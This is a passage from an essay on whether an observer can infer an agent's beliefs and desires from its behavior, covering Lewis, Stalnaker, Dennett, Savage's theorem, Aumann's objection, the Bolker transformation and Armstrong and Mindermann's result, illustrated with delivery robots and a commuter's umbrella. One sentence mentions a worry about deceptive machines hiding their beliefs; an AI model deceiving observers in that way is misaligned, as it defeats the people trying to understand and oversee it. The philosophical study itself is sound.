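- *Truthfulness*: Karl's attitudes fit a shared practice of trying to say true things in his language.
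- *Generativity*: a finite and reasonably simple set of rules generates the meanings of his sentences.
- *Manifestation*: unless he has a reason to deceive, Karl is disposed to say what he believes.
- *Triangle*: Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether he expresses them in his language or we express them in ours.

Only charity and rationalization apply to an agent that doesn't speak, and Lewis prefers to start with these two constraints. He would use them to determine Karl's beliefs and desires, treating speech as one more kind of behavior, and then work out what Karl's words mean. He doubts that Davidson's method is adequate, because it doesn't use truthfulness or require the ascribed beliefs to make sense of what Karl does apart from speaking. Lewis thinks Davidson's problem might have many solutions even if the full problem has only one.

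In his 1983 postscripts to the paper, Lewis corrects it by interpreting Karl as a member of a kind. His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. In one defective calculator, this state no longer has its normal effects. Lewis says the number is still in the register, because the state stores that number in 58Cs generally.

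This gives us a reason to say that a robot with a miswired camera has a false belief, if the same internal state goes with an accurate belief in other robots of its model. But Lewis admits that it may be unclear which kind an individual belongs to, and that the choice of kind may change which beliefs we attribute to it. A robot could belong to a production run, a model line and a class of delivery robots, and its wiring might be normal in one of these groups and defective in another.

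Lewis accepts some indeterminacy. The grammar of a language may have several equally good descriptions, and a compulsive thief may have desires so confused that every interpretation is a compromise. But he does not accept that two different assignments of belief and desire could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. He writes that anyone who proved that the known constraints allowed this would have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints.

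Lewis calls it a credo that if two different interpretations satisfy all the known constraints perfectly, a constraint is missing. This is reasonable to the extent that we are already sure the agent has definite beliefs and desires, as most of us are about people. If the agent is an unfamiliar machine, two perfect interpretations might show either that a constraint is missing or that the machine has no definite belief on the matter.

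### Perverse interpretations

Nine years later Lewis supplied something close to the proof himself. Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), considers an interpretation made up of two functions. C gives the probability of each possible world, a world being one complete way that things might be. V gives the value of each world by the agent's basic standards. After evidence E, the value of an action b is its expected utility:

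value(b) = Σ_w C(w | b, E) · V(w)

Here C(w | b, E) is the probability of world w given the evidence E and the action b.

C and V fit the agent if, whatever evidence it receives, it takes an action with the highest value.

Lewis then groups together the worlds in which the agent receives the same evidence and behaves the same way. Only each group's totals affect what the agent should do. If two worlds in a group swap their probabilities and values, the totals stay the same, so the new interpretation fits exactly as well as the old one.

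Suppose a robot's sensors can find sealed parcels but can't detect what is inside them. Turning left delivers the parcel, and turning right leaves it behind, which has a value of 0. The numbers below are invented.

| If the robot turns left, it delivers | Sensible interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| medicine | probability 0.9, value 10 | probability 0.1, value −10 |
| a bomb | probability 0.1, value −10 | probability 0.9, value 10 |
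| Expected value of turning left | 8 | 8 |

On the sensible interpretation, the robot is fairly sure that it is delivering medicine and wants to do so, while on the perverse one it is fairly sure that it is delivering a bomb and wants to do that. Both predict a left turn, and their predictions will always match because the robot cannot detect any difference between a world where it is delivering medicine and one where it is delivering a bomb.

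Lewis presumes that people's beliefs and desires are about more *natural* properties, meaning properties shared by things that really do resemble each other. Green is more natural than "grue", which philosophers apply to anything that is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. So Lewis thinks we should interpret people as believing that emeralds are green, not grue. Similarly, we should interpret them as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want a life that lasts an even number of weeks. He holds that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that naturalness is part of what makes something the content of a belief or desire. A person can still have a strange intention, but only if something about them positively supports that interpretation.

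How much this helps depends on the agent's senses. If we give the robot an X-ray scanner and it refuses to deliver any parcel in which it sees a bomb, then under the perverse interpretation it must want to deliver bombs that it hasn't scanned but not bombs that it has. Lewis's presumption counts against such a contrived desire. Without the scanner, however, the perverse desire is just to deliver a bomb, which is no less natural than a desire to deliver medicine.

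Something other than naturalness has to exclude this interpretation. Elliott (2023) stresses in *Radical Misinterpretation* that naturalness was only one of several constraints Lewis used to break ties. Others limit which basic desires are intelligible (a basic craving for a saucer of mud is not) and which hypotheses an agent could find plausible before seeing any evidence. But these limits come from common-sense psychology, which people developed to understand one another. They give little guidance about what a robot might want, and they can't easily rule out a desire to deliver bombs, since some people have built robots to do that. It may be better to conclude that a robot without a scanner has no beliefs about what parcels contain.

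Elliott also compares these additional constraints to choosing a unit and a zero point for temperature. The comparison is apt in that both narrow many workable schemes down to one. But the zero point of a temperature scale is a convention, and Lewis needs the preference for sensible interpretations to be more than a convention, so taking the comparison further would undermine his view.

### Stalnaker's causal tie

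Stalnaker doubts that naturalness addresses the problem at all. In *Inquiry* (1984), he considers defining belief and desire through action alone. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote his definitions in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), and they closely resemble success semantics and the parallel account of desire. On these definitions, a belief that P is a tendency to do what would fulfill one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true, and desire is defined in turn by reference to belief. An interpreter who attributes different beliefs to an agent can therefore compensate by attributing different desires.

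Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, argues that Lewis's preference for natural properties works best when there is a language to interpret, because it restricts what the language's predicates can stand for. A pattern of behavior has no predicates, and requiring an agent's beliefs to be statable using natural properties wouldn't prevent an interpreter from pairing the wrong belief with a compensating desire. The fork example supports Stalnaker, since "the parcel is on the right" is as natural a thing to believe as "the parcel is on the left".

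Stalnaker's own solution adds a causal tie between beliefs and facts. In *Inquiry*, roughly, a state is a belief that P if, under optimal conditions, the agent would be in that state only if P were true, and because P was true. This condition doesn't mention what the agent wants. If, under optimal conditions, the robot's memory is in a certain state only when there is a parcel on the left, and because the parcel is there, then that state is a belief that the parcel is on the left. Since the robot turns left when it is in this state, we can then infer that it wants the parcel.

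Lewis was reluctant to impose such a constraint from outside, partly because he wanted an account of content on which an exact duplicate of you in very different surroundings would share many of your beliefs. Stalnaker is willing to give up that requirement. He thinks we can explain what you and the duplicate have in common without positing content that depends only on what is inside each of you.

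A bigger difficulty is deciding which conditions count as optimal. Suppose engineers build a robot to avoid parcels, but someone plugs its camera cable in backwards. It turns toward every parcel it sees, just like a working robot that wants parcels. The memory state that occurs when a parcel is on the left is a false belief that it is on the right if the reversed cable is a fault, but a true belief that it is on the left if the cable is simply how this robot works. The causes are the same in both descriptions. To decide which conditions are optimal, we seem to need a standard for when the robot is working properly, and the obvious standard is its purpose.

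The causal tie still rules out arbitrary exchanges of belief and desire. It leaves a narrower question about faults, which an engineer with the robot's blueprints could often answer.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett makes the appeal to purpose openly. His *intentional stance* is a strategy for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent, and he describes it as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
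2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a first approximation, this means every truth that its experience has made available and that is relevant to its interests.
3. Work out what it ought to desire on the same basis. For an animal, this starts with survival, food and the absence of pain, and then includes whatever the animal believes will help it get them.
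4. Predict that it will act to satisfy those desires in light of those beliefs.

Davidson works out the agent's desires late in his procedure, but Dennett uses the agent's interests from the second step of his. A delivery robot and a wallpaper-inspection robot might have identical cameras and travel down the same corridor. By Dennett's procedure, the delivery robot ought to have beliefs about the parcels and the inspection robot about the walls.

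For Dennett, any system that this strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply such views to AI agents, each built around a language model, in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent invited every resident to a Valentine's Day party and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that its behavior would be very hard to explain without ascribing to it the goal of holding a party. That seems right, although an agent that mainly wanted to talk to everyone, and believed that a party was a good excuse, might have made many of the same visits. We don't have to guess here, because the agent's initial description included the goal of planning the party.

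Dennett didn't think a simple system's behavior would single out one interpretation. We might say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but much the same device could control the temperature of an oven or a fish tank, and nothing in its mechanism is specifically about rooms. If we give the thermostat eyes, several ways of heating the room and some knowledge of its occupants, it could do its job unaltered in fewer other settings. More complex systems therefore tend to leave fewer interpretations open, as the robot did when we added a scanner.

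### When good interpretations disagree

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explains what he thinks makes an interpretation correct. His examples are pictures of black and white stripes in which varying numbers of dots have been flipped at random. On his account, a pattern is real if someone can use it to describe the picture more briefly than by listing every dot. Two people may see different patterns in the same picture, each treating different dots as noise, and both of their descriptions may be shorter than the full list. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns in behavior in the same sense. An interpreter uses them to predict what an agent will do with little effort, and treats the failed predictions as noise.

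Dennett infers that two good interpretations of one agent could ascribe substantially different beliefs. They could even lead to different predictions, with no deeper fact to settle which one describes what the agent really believes. This goes beyond Davidson's comparison with two temperature scales, because the scales never lead to different predictions.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben watch a robot choose a corridor 100 times. Ann thinks it wants parcels but often fails to notice them in dim light. Ben thinks it wants to stay in bright corridors, where most of the parcels happen to be. He thinks it notices all the parcels but doesn't care about them. Ann and Ben make the same prediction in 88 trials and are right in 84 of those. In the other 12, each is right 6 times. Both predicted 90 of the 100 choices correctly, yet they disagree about whether the robot knows about the parcels in the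 dim corridors.

In his postscripts, Lewis gives two ways to describe an agent when equally good interpretations conflict. We can ascribe only what they all agree on, in which case we can't say whether this robot notices parcels in dim light. Or we can ascribe everything that any of them includes, in which case we say it both notices them and fails to. The first option is safer, but it leaves Ann and Ben's question unanswered.

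This kind of indeterminacy is a problem for someone who has to decide whether to send the robot into a dim warehouse, but it may be avoidable. A third interpretation, such as that the robot wants both parcels and light, might predict better than either of the first two. An engineer could also check whether anything inside the robot changes when a parcel appears in dim light. If nothing did, Ben would be wrong, however well he predicted. Dennett's conclusion is most convincing when such checks have also failed to separate the interpretations.

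### What a system ought to want

The obvious objection to the intentional stance is that what a system ought to believe and want depends on what it needs or what it is for. We can say what an animal ought to want because we know it needs food, and what a chess program ought to want because we know someone designed it to win. With an unfamiliar machine, we would have to find out the goal first, as in Flint's test of the go-karts.

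Dennett replies in part that the starting ascriptions are provisional, and we revise them if they predict badly. This works when different purposes lead to different behavior. It can't distinguish the robot that wants parcels from the faulty one that is meant to avoid them, since they behave identically.

In such cases, Dennett accepts that the purpose matters and denies that there is anything more definite to find. His 1987 example is a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. If its owner moves it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboa coins of the same size and weight, the state it enters on accepting one is no longer a mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. What the state indicates depends on what people now use the machine for.

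Dennett thinks the same is true of human beliefs, except that natural selection, rather than an owner, gave our internal states their functions. There is no record of what those functions are, so where they are unclear, the contents of our beliefs are unclear too. On this view, machines do not lack something that people have. It also follows that two observers who assign the soft-drink machine different jobs can disagree about whether it has made a mistake, and they cannot settle the matter by watching it accept more coins.

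## Do a rational agent's choices fix its beliefs?

Davidson, Lewis and Dennett assume that an agent is largely rational. Decision theorists have worked out what follows if it is perfectly rational, meaning that it always maximizes expected utility. Suppose an observer can offer such an agent any choice and see what it picks. This is better evidence than anyone has about a real person, but it still doesn't show what the agent believes unless the observer also assumes something about what it wants.

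### Ramsey's coin

Someone may accept a bet because she thinks she will win it or because she badly wants the prize. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Frank Ramsey proposed a way to separate belief from desire. It starts with an *ethically neutral* proposition p, meaning that the person values any two possible worlds equally if they differ only in whether p is true. For most people, "the serial number on this banknote is even" would qualify.

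Suppose a commuter would rather spend Saturday at the sea than at home. We offer her two gambles. One sends her to the sea if the serial number is even and keeps her at home if it is odd, and the other does the reverse. If she is indifferent between the gambles, and b is her degree of belief that the number is even, then:

b · u(sea) + (1 − b) · u(home) = b · u(home) + (1 − b) · u(sea)

This simplifies to (2b − 1) · (u(sea) − u(home)) = 0. She prefers the sea, so the second factor isn't zero and b must be 0.5, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* explain. We therefore know that she treats the banknote like a fair coin, even though we don't know how much she likes either place.

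The coin lets us measure her utilities. We assign 0 to a day at home and 1 to a day at the sea. If she is indifferent between a day at the museum and a coin toss between sea and home, the museum is worth 0.5. If she is indifferent between a picnic and a toss between museum and home, the picnic is worth 0.25. We can divide the scale as finely as we like by repeating this step.

With utilities in hand, we can measure her belief in any other proposition q. Find three outcomes α, β and γ such that she is indifferent between getting α for certain and a gamble that gives β if q is true and γ if it is false. Then:

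P(q) = (u(α) − u(γ)) / (u(β) − u(γ))

For example, suppose a gamble sends her to the sea if Friday's train is late and keeps her at home otherwise. If she is indifferent between this gamble and the picnic, she thinks the train has a 25% chance of being late.

This calculation assumes that the sea is worth as much to her after a late train. If a late train would leave her too tired to enjoy more than half the trip, the same indifference means she thinks a late train is 50% likely. Ramsey saw this difficulty, and in a footnote he requires the prize β to include the truth of q, and γ its falsity, so the prize here is "the sea after a late train". But to place that prize on the utility scale, we would need to offer her a gamble in which the banknote determines whether the train is late. Ramsey imagined an experimenter whom the subject believes to have the power of the Almighty. Baccelli (2017),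 in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, seems right that Ramsey's approach doesn't solve the problem without such an experimenter. If its framework never lets the same prize occur in two different circumstances, we can't state the question in it, and if it does, the approach faces the same ambiguity as other methods.

### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) does not use the coin. Savage distinguishes *states* (the ways the world might turn out) from *consequences* (what the agent ends up with). An *act* assigns a consequence to every state. The agent ranks all possible acts, including many that nobody could perform.

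If this ranking satisfies Savage's postulates, there is a probability function p and a utility function u such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. For a finite number of states, the expected utility of an act f is:

EU(f) = Σ_s p(s) · u(f(s))

Savage's own version has infinitely many states and an integral in place of the sum. By the theorem, p is unique, and u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem derives both the beliefs and the goal from choices, which seems to be what an observer needs.

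Two of Savage's postulates connect bets with beliefs. The third requires that an agent who prefers one consequence to another still prefer it given any event that matters to its choices. The fourth requires that the size of the prize not affect which of two events the agent would rather bet on. Baccelli points out that a perfectly rational person can violate the fourth. It rules out anyone who becomes more cautious about money in some states than in others, which isn't irrational.

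Even an agent that satisfies every postulate may not have the probabilities that the theorem assigns to it. The formula applies u only to the consequence f(s), so a consequence has the same utility in every state. The probability function p is unique only among explanations that share this feature.

### The umbrella

To see what happens without it, let u(s, a) be the utility of taking action a if the state is s. Pick any positive number k(s) for each state, and define a new probability and a new utility:

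p′(s) = p(s) · k(s) / Z

u′(s, a) = Z · u(s, a) / k(s)

where Z = Σ_s p(s) · k(s), which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply p′ by u′, both k and Z cancel. Every action therefore has exactly the expected utility it had before, and the agent makes exactly the same choices.

Suppose our commuter takes an umbrella to work. She loses nothing if she has it when it rains or leaves it at home when it's dry. Here are two explanations of her choice.

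| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Loss from being caught wet | 10 | 2.5 |
| Loss from carrying it on a dry day | 1 | 4 |
| Expected utility of taking it | 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8 | 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 0.2 × (−10) = −2 | 0.8 × (−2.5) = −2 |

B comes from A by setting k to 4 for rain and ¼ for a dry day, which happens to make Z equal 1. Under A, she thinks it will probably stay dry but hates getting wet. Under B, she expects rain, doesn't mind it much and finds umbrellas a nuisance. Any probability of rain q between 0 and 1 gives the same two expected utilities if the losses are 2/q and 0.8/(1 − q).

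Offering her bets for money doesn't show what she believes. Suppose she is indifferent about paying $2 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. If a dollar is worth 1 to her in any weather, she thinks rain is 20% likely. On B, though, she thinks rain is 80% likely, and a dollar is worth 0.25 to her in the rain and 4 on a dry day. The expected value to her of the $10 prize is then 0.8 × 10 × 0.25 = 2, and that of the $2 she pays is 0.8 × 2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 2 × 4 = 2, so B predicts the same indifference.

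Lewis's perverse interpretation swapped only worlds that the robot could not tell apart, whereas A and B differ about rain, which the commuter can see and bet on. If we find B less plausible because few people mind carrying an umbrella that much, we are relying on what we already know about people's desires.

The commuter's choices do determine the product of probability and utility in each state, apart from a common scale and zero point. Here the products are −2 for getting wet and −0.8 for carrying the umbrella on a dry day. Baccelli reports that several decision theorists recommend stopping there, because the products are enough to predict many aspects of behavior. That is reasonable for someone who wants to predict whether she will take her umbrella, but it doesn't help a neighbor who wants to know how likely she thinks rain is.

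### Aumann's letter to Savage

According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), the economist Robert Aumann pointed out to Leonard Savage that Savage's probabilities are unique only if utility is assumed to be the same in every state. The *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* was printed in 1987 in a collection of essays on decisions under uncertainty. Jacques Drèze, who edited the collection, had described the same problem in 1961.

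Aumann gave the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Baccelli makes the man, Mr. Smith, a surgeon whose wife wants to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets. In each version below, x dollars are worth x to Mr. Smith if his wife survives, but his attitude to money changes if she dies.

| If his wife dies, he would be | Value of x dollars to him then | Probability he gives to her death | What his bets suggest |
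|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | √x | ½ | no consistent belief |
| ascetic | −x | ⅓ | less likely than an impossible event |
| devastated | the same for every x | ½ | 0 |
| downhearted | x/2 | ½ | ⅓ |

The cautious husband's bets contradict each other. He can bet either on his wife's death or on an event that he considers 10% likely and that can happen only if she survives. For a $100 prize he prefers the 10% event, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a $9 prize he prefers to bet on her death, because 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. If his wife died, the ascetic would give up all worldly concerns and not want the money, so he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death.

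Both of these men violate one of Savage's postulates, so the decision theorist would notice that something was wrong. The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all the postulates, and their bets look like those of men who value money the same way whatever happens and are more optimistic about the operation than they really are. According to Baccelli, we can safely conclude only one thing about Mr. Smith's beliefs in these cases: if his bets show that he cares what he gets in some event, he gives that event a probability above zero. We can't tell which of two such events he thinks is more likely.

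Savage replied that Aumann had described the consequences incorrectly. In his view, Mr. Smith is comparing combinations such as "$50 and the operation has failed", not just sums of money. Mr. Smith can then legitimately value $50 differently after a failed operation, while each consequence still has only one value. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory requires the agent to rank acts that give the same consequence in every state, and one of these would now give Mr. Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even in the states where it fails. Baccelli also objects that the new description makes state-dependent utility impossible by definition, although insurance economists have good reasons to study it. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, quotes Savage as conceding that the problem was serious but saying that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

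The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1990 that it isn't obvious what "the same value in every state" means. In an example like theirs, a dollar will soon buy 100, 125 or 150 yen. A trader thinks the three rates equally likely, and a dollar is worth the same to her at each of them, so a yen is worth less to her when a dollar buys more yen. An observer who assumed that a yen always has the same value would conclude from the same bets that she gives the three rates probabilities of about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. Her bets satisfy the postulates in either currency. As Tsakas puts it, the postulates establish only that some explanation with constant utilities exists, not that it is the correct one.

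Techniques for eliciting probabilities in practice, including the payment schemes known as scoring rules, inherit the problem, because they rely on theorems like Savage's.

### Jeffrey's theory and the Bolker transformation

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Davidson used in his unified theory, acts, states and consequences are all propositions, and the agent ranks them by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. The *desirability* of a proposition X, written v(X), is the average desirability of the ways X could be true, weighted by their probabilities. This might seem to remove the umbrella problem, because "it rains" is already part of what the agent evaluates.

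A different ambiguity takes its place. Ethan Bolker, the mathematician who worked out the theory's foundations, and Jeffrey showed that the following change leaves the ranking of propositions exactly as it was:

p′(X) = p(X) · (c · v(X) + d)

v′(X) = (a · v(X) + b) / (c · v(X) + d)

The numbers a, b, c and d can take any values that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which preserves the order of the desirabilities.
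- c · v(X) + d > 0 for every proposition X with a positive probability, which keeps the new probabilities positive.
- c · v(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true. This keeps its probability at 1.

Suppose someone hopes for sun tomorrow. The table shows the transformation with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

| Tomorrow brings | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
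|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| cloud | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| rain | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| sun or cloud | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
| sun or rain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| cloud or rain | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.4 |

Both versions rank the six propositions in the same order, including the tie between "cloud" and "sun or rain". In the old version, sun and rain are equally likely. In the new one, sun is three times as likely as rain, but the person dreads rain more than she longs for sun.

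This leaves less freedom than the umbrella example did, because the factor that multiplies each probability depends on the desirability and can't be chosen separately for each state. The probabilities become unique if there is no limit to how good or how bad a proposition can be. The second condition would then fail for some proposition if c were anything but zero, so c must be zero and p′ equals p. But this assumes something about what the agent wants. The observer could instead ask the person whether she thinks sun or rain is more likely, which would give a different kind of evidence from her preferences. Davidson's interpreter therefore needs either that assumption or that kind of answer to infer a definite probability from a speaker's preferences among sentences.

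### Do the numbers describe the agent?

Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) argues that representation theorems such as Savage's don't show that an agent really has the probabilities they assign to it. Preferences that satisfy the theorems' postulates also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume expected utility theory.

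For example, we could represent the commuter's beliefs on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 10 (certain), using b = 9p + 1. If p is 0.2 for rain and 0.8 for a dry day, her degrees of belief are 2.8 and 8.2. They add up to 11, even though one of the two is certain to happen and certainty is only 10 on this scale. To predict her choices, we also have to change the decision rule so that she weights each utility by (b − 1)/9 instead of b. She will then take her umbrella exactly when an expected utility maximizer would.

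One reply is that nothing of substance has changed. *Realism and representations in decision theory* builds on Zynda's example and proposes an account of when two such representations are different ways of saying the same thing. The 1-to-10 scale is a good candidate, because it ranks propositions from least to most likely in the same order, and a belief halfway between impossible and certain is still halfway. This is much closer to Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius than the two robots at the fork were. The reply doesn't work for the umbrella, because A and B disagree about whether rain is more likely than not.

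Another reply is to assume expected utility theory openly. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the theorem is for. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* criticizes decision theorists for seldom distinguishing between justifying their claims about rational belief and desire and measuring how strongly someone believes or desires something. Measurement can rely on a theory, just as reading a mercury thermometer relies on a theory of how mercury expands. But a proof that rational people must have probabilities can't start by assuming that they do. Ramsey's own view on this shifted in his 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, which drops the psychological reading of subjective probability and treats it as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility.

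Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011) that representation theorems can't be used either to define degrees of belief and utilities or to justify the rules that rational people are supposed to follow. Even perfectly orderly choices don't reveal the decision rule behind them, so an observer has to assume one before treating the probabilities inferred from those choices as the agent's beliefs.

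### What economists add to choices

Economists have proposed several ways to recover beliefs when utilities differ from state to state. Each of them adds something to ordinary bets.

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler add hypothetical preferences. In Baccelli's account of their theorem, the observer starts with the products that ordinary choices reveal, which for the commuter are −2 and −0.8. The observer then asks her to compare lotteries with stated probabilities over combinations of weather and outcome. Suppose she is indifferent between a dry day spent carrying the umbrella and a lottery with a 10% chance of getting wet in the rain and a 90% chance of a dry day without the umbrella. She uses the stated probabilities instead of her own, so her answer depends only on her utilities. It implies that getting wet is ten times as bad as carrying the umbrella. Dividing the products by utilities of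 −10 and −1 gives probabilities of 0.2 for rain and 0.8 for dry weather, so explanation A is correct.

The method also requires her to rank the outcomes within each state the same way in both sets of questions. The larger problem is that she could never actually choose between the lotteries. Rain is 10% likely in one and impossible in the other, so she would have to choose what to believe about the weather as well as what to carry. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. This approach would help little with Flint's worry about deceptive machines, since it relies on what the agent says it would prefer.

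Hypothetical preferences help only partly with the devastated husband. If he is indifferent to money after his wife's death even in the hypothetical lotteries, we learn that his bets ignored her death because of this indifference, not because he considered her death impossible. But we still can't tell whether he thinks her death is 5% or 50% likely. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) also uses hypothetical preferences to separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities, but these preferences are conditional on events. Its key axiom, extended Pareto, comes from the theory of group decisions. Roughly, if someone would prefer one option to another given rain and also given snow, she must prefer it given "rain or snow".

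Karni also designed practical mechanisms. Tsakas describes one from 1999 that assumes limits on how much utility each state can provide and gets closer to the agent's actual beliefs as the stakes grow without bound, so it requires enormous or hypothetical payments. Drèze instead used cases where agents can influence which state occurs, and Karni later developed a version in which they also receive signals. For example, an archer who gets $100 for missing a target may miss on purpose, so an ordinary bet doesn't reliably reveal how accurate he thinks he is. But the effort he makes to hit or miss is evidence of how much he values each result. This approach doesn't work if the agent has no influence over the state, as with Mr. Smith and his wife's operation. Tsakas adds that it doesn't apply to facts that are already settled.

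In Jay Lu's method (2019), as Tsakas summarizes it, the observer gives the agent information and records how often it makes each choice under different information conditions. Suppose the commuter sees a forecast each morning that is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. On both A and B she takes the umbrella after a forecast of rain and leaves it after a dry one, so her response to each forecast doesn't help us choose between A and B. But if rain is 20% likely, she will see a forecast of rain on 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of mornings, while if rain is 80% likely, she will see one on 68%. If she carries the umbrella on about 32% of mornings, that favors A.

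Tsakas calls this method very promising and says its only potential drawback is that it needs a lot of data. The umbrella example suggests another drawback, which is that the inference requires her expectations to match the actual frequencies. That is an assumption about the belief we are trying to measure. How often she sees a forecast of rain depends on how often it really rains, so if B were true of her but she were wrong about the climate, she would still carry the umbrella on 32% of mornings in a place where it rains on 20% of days.

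Tsakas's own proposal adds a second question that the agent has no personal stake in. His example is a woman whose husband is completely paralyzed by a neurological illness and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering. If it is worth three times as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, she thinks his chance is 75%.

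Now suppose the husband is in a drug trial. She knows he had a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, but she doesn't know which he received. Whether he got the drug is the *proxy*. She cares whether he recovers but, if he does, she doesn't care whether he had the drug. Bets on the drug that count only if he recovers will therefore reveal her beliefs about it, because a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he got the drug. The same goes for bets that count only if he stays paralyzed.

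Suppose, for illustration, that these bets show she would be 60% confident that he had the drug if he recovered, and 20% confident if he didn't. Let r be the probability she gives to his recovery. The overall chance of the drug is 50%, so 0.6r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.5, which gives r = 0.75. By Bayes' rule, she would put his chance of recovery at 0.4 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 60% if he had the placebo, which is also what she would have believed without the trial. If an explanation of her bets had her consider his recovery only 50% likely, it would also have her put the chance of the drug at 40%, but she knows it is 50%.

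Although the method uses only real bets, it also needs assumptions about the wife, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Baccelli's conclusion that choices can never be enough. It assumes that she believes the 50% figure, that she thinks the drug affects recovery, and that she has no preference about the drug given her husband's health. The last assumption would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in econometrics, which also replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. The method also fails if, like the devastated Mr. Smith, the wife would not care about money at all in one of the outcomes, because we would learn nothing from bets that count only in that outcome.

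Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by supplying the goal, and their agents do not have to satisfy Savage's postulates. The experimenter defines success so that it counts the same whichever state the agent is in. If we can't give a robot its goals, we might still be able to infer its beliefs using a proxy. For example, if the robot associates colors with places, we could use the color of a parcel's label to find out where the robot thinks the parcel is. We would have to know that the robot doesn't care about the color once the parcel's location is settled. This is much less than knowing its whole goal, but it is still a fact about what the robot wants.

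## What can be inferred when the agent's rationality is unknown?

Even a perfectly rational agent's choices do not fully determine its beliefs. If the agent may be irrational, the observer has to infer its decision rule too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the observer cannot determine what the agent wants from behavior alone, however much of it is observed. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

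### Every goal fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind a machine that watches a person in order to serve that person's goals, and they give it every advantage. It knows how the environment works, and it knows the person's complete policy. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A decision rule D is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It covers everything that comes between wanting and acting, including skill, bias, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A pair (D, R) is *compatible* with the policy π if

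D(R) = π

Their theorem has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, some decision rule D gives D(R) = π.
- For every decision rule D, and every policy π that D can produce at all, some reward function R gives D(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let D be the rule that returns π for every reward function. Then D(R) = π for the chosen R. The second part is true by definition, since a rule can produce π only if it returns π for some reward function.

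The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but the consequence is serious. An observer who knows everything the agent would ever do, but assumes nothing about its decision rule, cannot rule out any reward function.

Watching an agent in more environments can reveal more about its reward function if we know that the agent always acts optimally. For example, if a robot has only ever handled parcels, its behavior doesn't show whether it prefers parcels to letters, but we can put it in a building with both. If the robot is optimal, its behavior in each new building rules out the reward functions under which that behavior would be a mistake. But if the robot may make mistakes, observing it in more buildings rules out nothing. Suppose we record its policies in 1,000 buildings. A decision rule that returns the recorded policy for each building, whatever the reward, fits all 1,000 records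 and is compatible with every reward function.

A machine that has to act on its guess can therefore do badly. The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible, a result that Armstrong and Mindermann apply. Suppose one of two buttons is worth 1 to the person and the other −1. Pressing the wrong one gives a regret of 2. If the machine tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 whichever button is right, and no other method guarantees less.

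### A robot that errs in dim light

Suppose a robot at a fork behaves as follows. In bright light it turns toward the parcel, whichever side it is on. In dim light it always turns right. This gives four situations, and the robot's turns are:

| | Parcel on the left | Parcel on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light | left | right |
| Dim light | right | right |

Most of us would say that the robot wants the parcel and sees poorly in dim light. That explanation and four others follow. A mistake is a turn that earns less reward than the alternative would have.

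| The robot wants | Its decision rule | Mistakes in the four situations |
|---|---|---|
| to reach the parcel | best action in bright light, always right in dim light | 1 |
| to avoid the parcel | worst action in bright light, always right in dim light | 3 |
| nothing | make the turns in the table above, whatever the reward | 0 |
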